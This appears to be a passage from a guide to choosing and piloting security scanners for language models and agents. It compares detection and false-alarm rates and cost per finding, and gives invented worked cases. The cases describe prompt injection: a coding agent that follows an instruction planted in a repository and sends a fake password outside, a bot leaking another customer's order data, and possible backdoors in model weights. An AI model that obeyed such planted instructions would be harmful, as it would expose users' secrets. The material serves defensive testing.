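$$\text{share found} = \frac{\text{planted weaknesses found}}{\text{planted weaknesses}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless controls flagged}}{\text{harmless controls}}$$

*The Devil Wears Markdown* used 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. YARA searches files for patterns, and OSS-Detect-Backdoor looks for signs of backdoors in software.

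| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Share found | Harmless skills flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 of 80 | 91% | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| YARA | 73 of 80 | 91% | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 80 | 33% | 17 of 60 | 28% |

If the test had included only malicious skills, Cisco's scanner and YARA would have looked equally good. OSS-Detect-Backdoor did little better than a tool that flagged 30% of skills at random. Cisco's scanner did worse on both rates when its optional LLM analyser was turned on with a small local model, finding 85% of the malicious skills and flagging 67% of the harmless ones.

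A small pilot can only reveal large differences. If a scanner finds 9 of 12 planted weaknesses, a standard 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 47% to 91%. A pilot of this size is enough to reject a scanner that finds only one weakness, but not to prefer a scanner that finds 9 over one that finds 8. Planting more weaknesses narrows the interval, while repeating the run has little effect.

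### Useful findings per hour and per dollar

A useful finding is a confirmed weakness that the team would act on. If 40 prompts exploit the same weakness, they count as one finding. Suppose two scanners survive the pilot with these results:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Useful findings | 8 | 6 |
| Staff hours for setup | 2 | 6 |
| Staff hours for reading results | 10 | 1 |
| Model charges | $90 | $30 |
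| Findings per staff hour | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Findings per $100, with staff at $60 an hour | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Scanner B is the better value, and its advantage grows the more often the team scans. The team has to set up a scanner only once, but every scan takes ten hours of reading with A and one hour with B. But if one of the weaknesses B missed could lead to the event the company fears most, A is the better choice despite the extra reading.

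If a deadline matters more than staff time, the team should count the hours from start to finish instead. *Securing the AI Agent* also reports the number of conversations used, which helps when the target limits requests.

### When do scorecards help?

A weighted scorecard gives each scanner a mark for every criterion, multiplies each mark by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. A high total can hide a gap that should disqualify the scanner. In this invented example, a company wants to know whether its agent misuses its tools, and the marks are out of 10.

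| Criterion | Weight | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes tool calls | 20% | 0 | 8 |
| Range of attacks | 25% | 9 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 25% | 9 | 7 |
| Ease of use | 15% | 9 | 6 |
| Price | 15% | 10 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 7.35 | 6.65 |

Tool X gets the highest total score, although it can't observe the event the company fears. It would still win if the weight for observing tool calls were raised to 25% and the other weights were reduced in proportion. The company should make the ability to observe tool calls a requirement and remove X before adding up the scores.

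Even combining accuracy measures into one score can lose information. Delaitre and colleagues kept the share of bugs found separate from the discrimination rate because two tools that behave very differently can have the same combined score.

Scorecards are more useful for comparing the tools that meet every requirement. They make a team state its priorities before it discusses favourite products, and they leave a record of why it chose one tool. OWASP follows its descriptions of nine red-teaming tools with a section of ratings, but a team's weights should reflect its own test. If a small change in the weights changes the winner, the tools are effectively tied and the team can pick the one it already knows.

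### When is a second scanner worth it?

A second scanner helps most when it examines something the first can't, such as model files or tool calls. It may also help if the two use different methods, such as static and adaptive attacks. *BlackIce* (2025), which packages several red-teaming tools in a container, reports that its static tools overlap to some extent.

Different scanners may run some of the same tests. PyRIT includes encoding tests inspired by garak's, according to Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios*. Giskard's *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners* explains how to run either of those tools through Giskard. A team that already uses garak would gain nothing from running the same probes through Giskard, but it could benefit from Giskard's own scan, which doesn't include those probes.

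The pilot can show what a second scanner would add. In the Wireshark test, Tool C found 17 bugs and Tool B found 13, including six that C also found. Together they found 24 of the 75 bugs, or 32%, compared with 23% for C alone. Tool H found all eight of the bugs that Tool G found, so using G alongside H would have added nothing.

When scanners' findings overlap little, some findings may be real problems that the other scanners missed, and others may be false alarms. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 35,600 skills that at least one of three scanners had flagged. For 82% of these skills, only one scanner had raised a flag. Xiong and Zhang, who found similar disagreement, see it as a sign that the scanners measure different things.

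The disagreement had some pattern, however. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills the registry had labelled malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 7% of those, but 75% of the skills labelled suspicious. This suggests the two can complement each other, though the registry's labels may not be independent of the scanners.

Using more than one scanner can produce more false alarms. If two scanners each independently flag 10% of harmless controls, a team that investigates every flag will investigate 19% of the controls. A team with little time could start with the findings that both scanners report. These are more likely to be real if the scanners use different methods, because two scanners that share a rule can make the same mistake.

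### Three worked illustrations

The cases below are worked illustrations with invented numbers, not reports of real scans.

#### A customer-service bot with one day available

The tester can reach this bot only through its web page. The risk, as described earlier, is that customer A sees one of customer B's order numbers. The tester has permission to attack the bot and has two test accounts with invented orders.

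The choice is Promptfoo with its browser connector, plus a fixed rule that searches each reply for the planted order number. Promptfoo's *Browser Provider* explains how to keep the page open between messages, which multi-turn attacks need. In this mode, Promptfoo runs only one test at a time. According to a copy of its 2025 documentation hosted by DagsHub, browser automation is 10 to 100 times slower than direct API calls, and anti-bot systems may block it.

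If each exchange takes 15 seconds, the scanner can make 240 an hour. Sixty conversations of eight turns would take two hours, and 240 single prompts would take another hour. That leaves time to set up the connection and read the results, but not for a full pilot. For a shorter check, the tester can ask for B's order while logged in as B, which should trigger the rule, and for A's order while logged in as A, which shouldn't. The tester can also check that each new conversation starts without messages from the last one.

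This combination can reach the page and detect the feared event without an LLM judge, but it misses anything the page doesn't show. For example, it wouldn't detect the bot changing B's order without mentioning it. Even for visible leaks, after 60 clean conversations the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence, if the conversations are independent.

PyRIT is a reasonable alternative for a team that already has PyRIT scripts. Microsoft's *Generic Playwright Target* describes how to connect PyRIT to a chatbot's web page.

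#### An open-weight model on an isolated network

A company has downloaded a model with 7 billion parameters and wants to run it on an isolated machine with one 24 GB graphics card. It fears that the file contains malware and that the model will give usable answers to requests on a list of prohibited subjects.

The choice is to scan the model file with ModelScan before anyone loads it, then test the model with garak and use a local LLM to judge a sample of the answers. The tester runs the model in vLLM and copies garak's data files from a machine with internet access beforehand.

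The model takes up 14 GB of the card, and a judge with 8 billion parameters would need another 16 GB, so the tester has to load the judge after garak has saved all the answers. Nothing leaves the network, and both scanners are free.

The largest remaining gap is adaptive attacks, which need the target and an attacking model to run at the same time. Both tools are also likely to miss a backdoor in the weights.

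If persuasion over several turns is the main worry, PyRIT with a small quantised attacker is a reasonable alternative to garak, though a clean result from a weak attacker would be less reassuring. *BlackIce* includes PyRIT, and its container could make the tools easier to move onto the isolated machine.

#### A coding agent tested on every release

This agent reads code repositories and uses MCP tools to edit files, run commands and post comments. The concern is that it will read an instruction planted in a repository and then send a fake password to an outside address. Evidence of this would be in the tool log.

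The choice is AI-Infra-Guard for the MCP servers and Promptfoo for the agent's behaviour. AI-Infra-Guard scans the servers at each release and whenever their tools change. Promptfoo runs a fixed set of attacks through planted files, using dummy tools, and a rule checks the traces for the fake password. Promptfoo can also tag each run with the code version it tested, which helps developers find the change that caused a failure.

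Suppose the set contains 12 attacks, and the team runs each one 20 times to catch those that work only occasionally. If a run takes two minutes and eight can run in parallel, the 240 runs take an hour. The team can also run the same tasks without the planted instructions, as controls, to check that the agent still does its job.

The remaining gaps are attacks that aren't in the fixed set and changes to the servers' tool descriptions between releases. A separate adaptive test every month or so would help with the first, and blocking unapproved changes would help with the second.

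A team that writes its tests in Python and is allowed to send its tool descriptions to Snyk's cloud could reasonably use Microsoft's RAMPART instead, with Snyk Agent Scan for the MCP servers.
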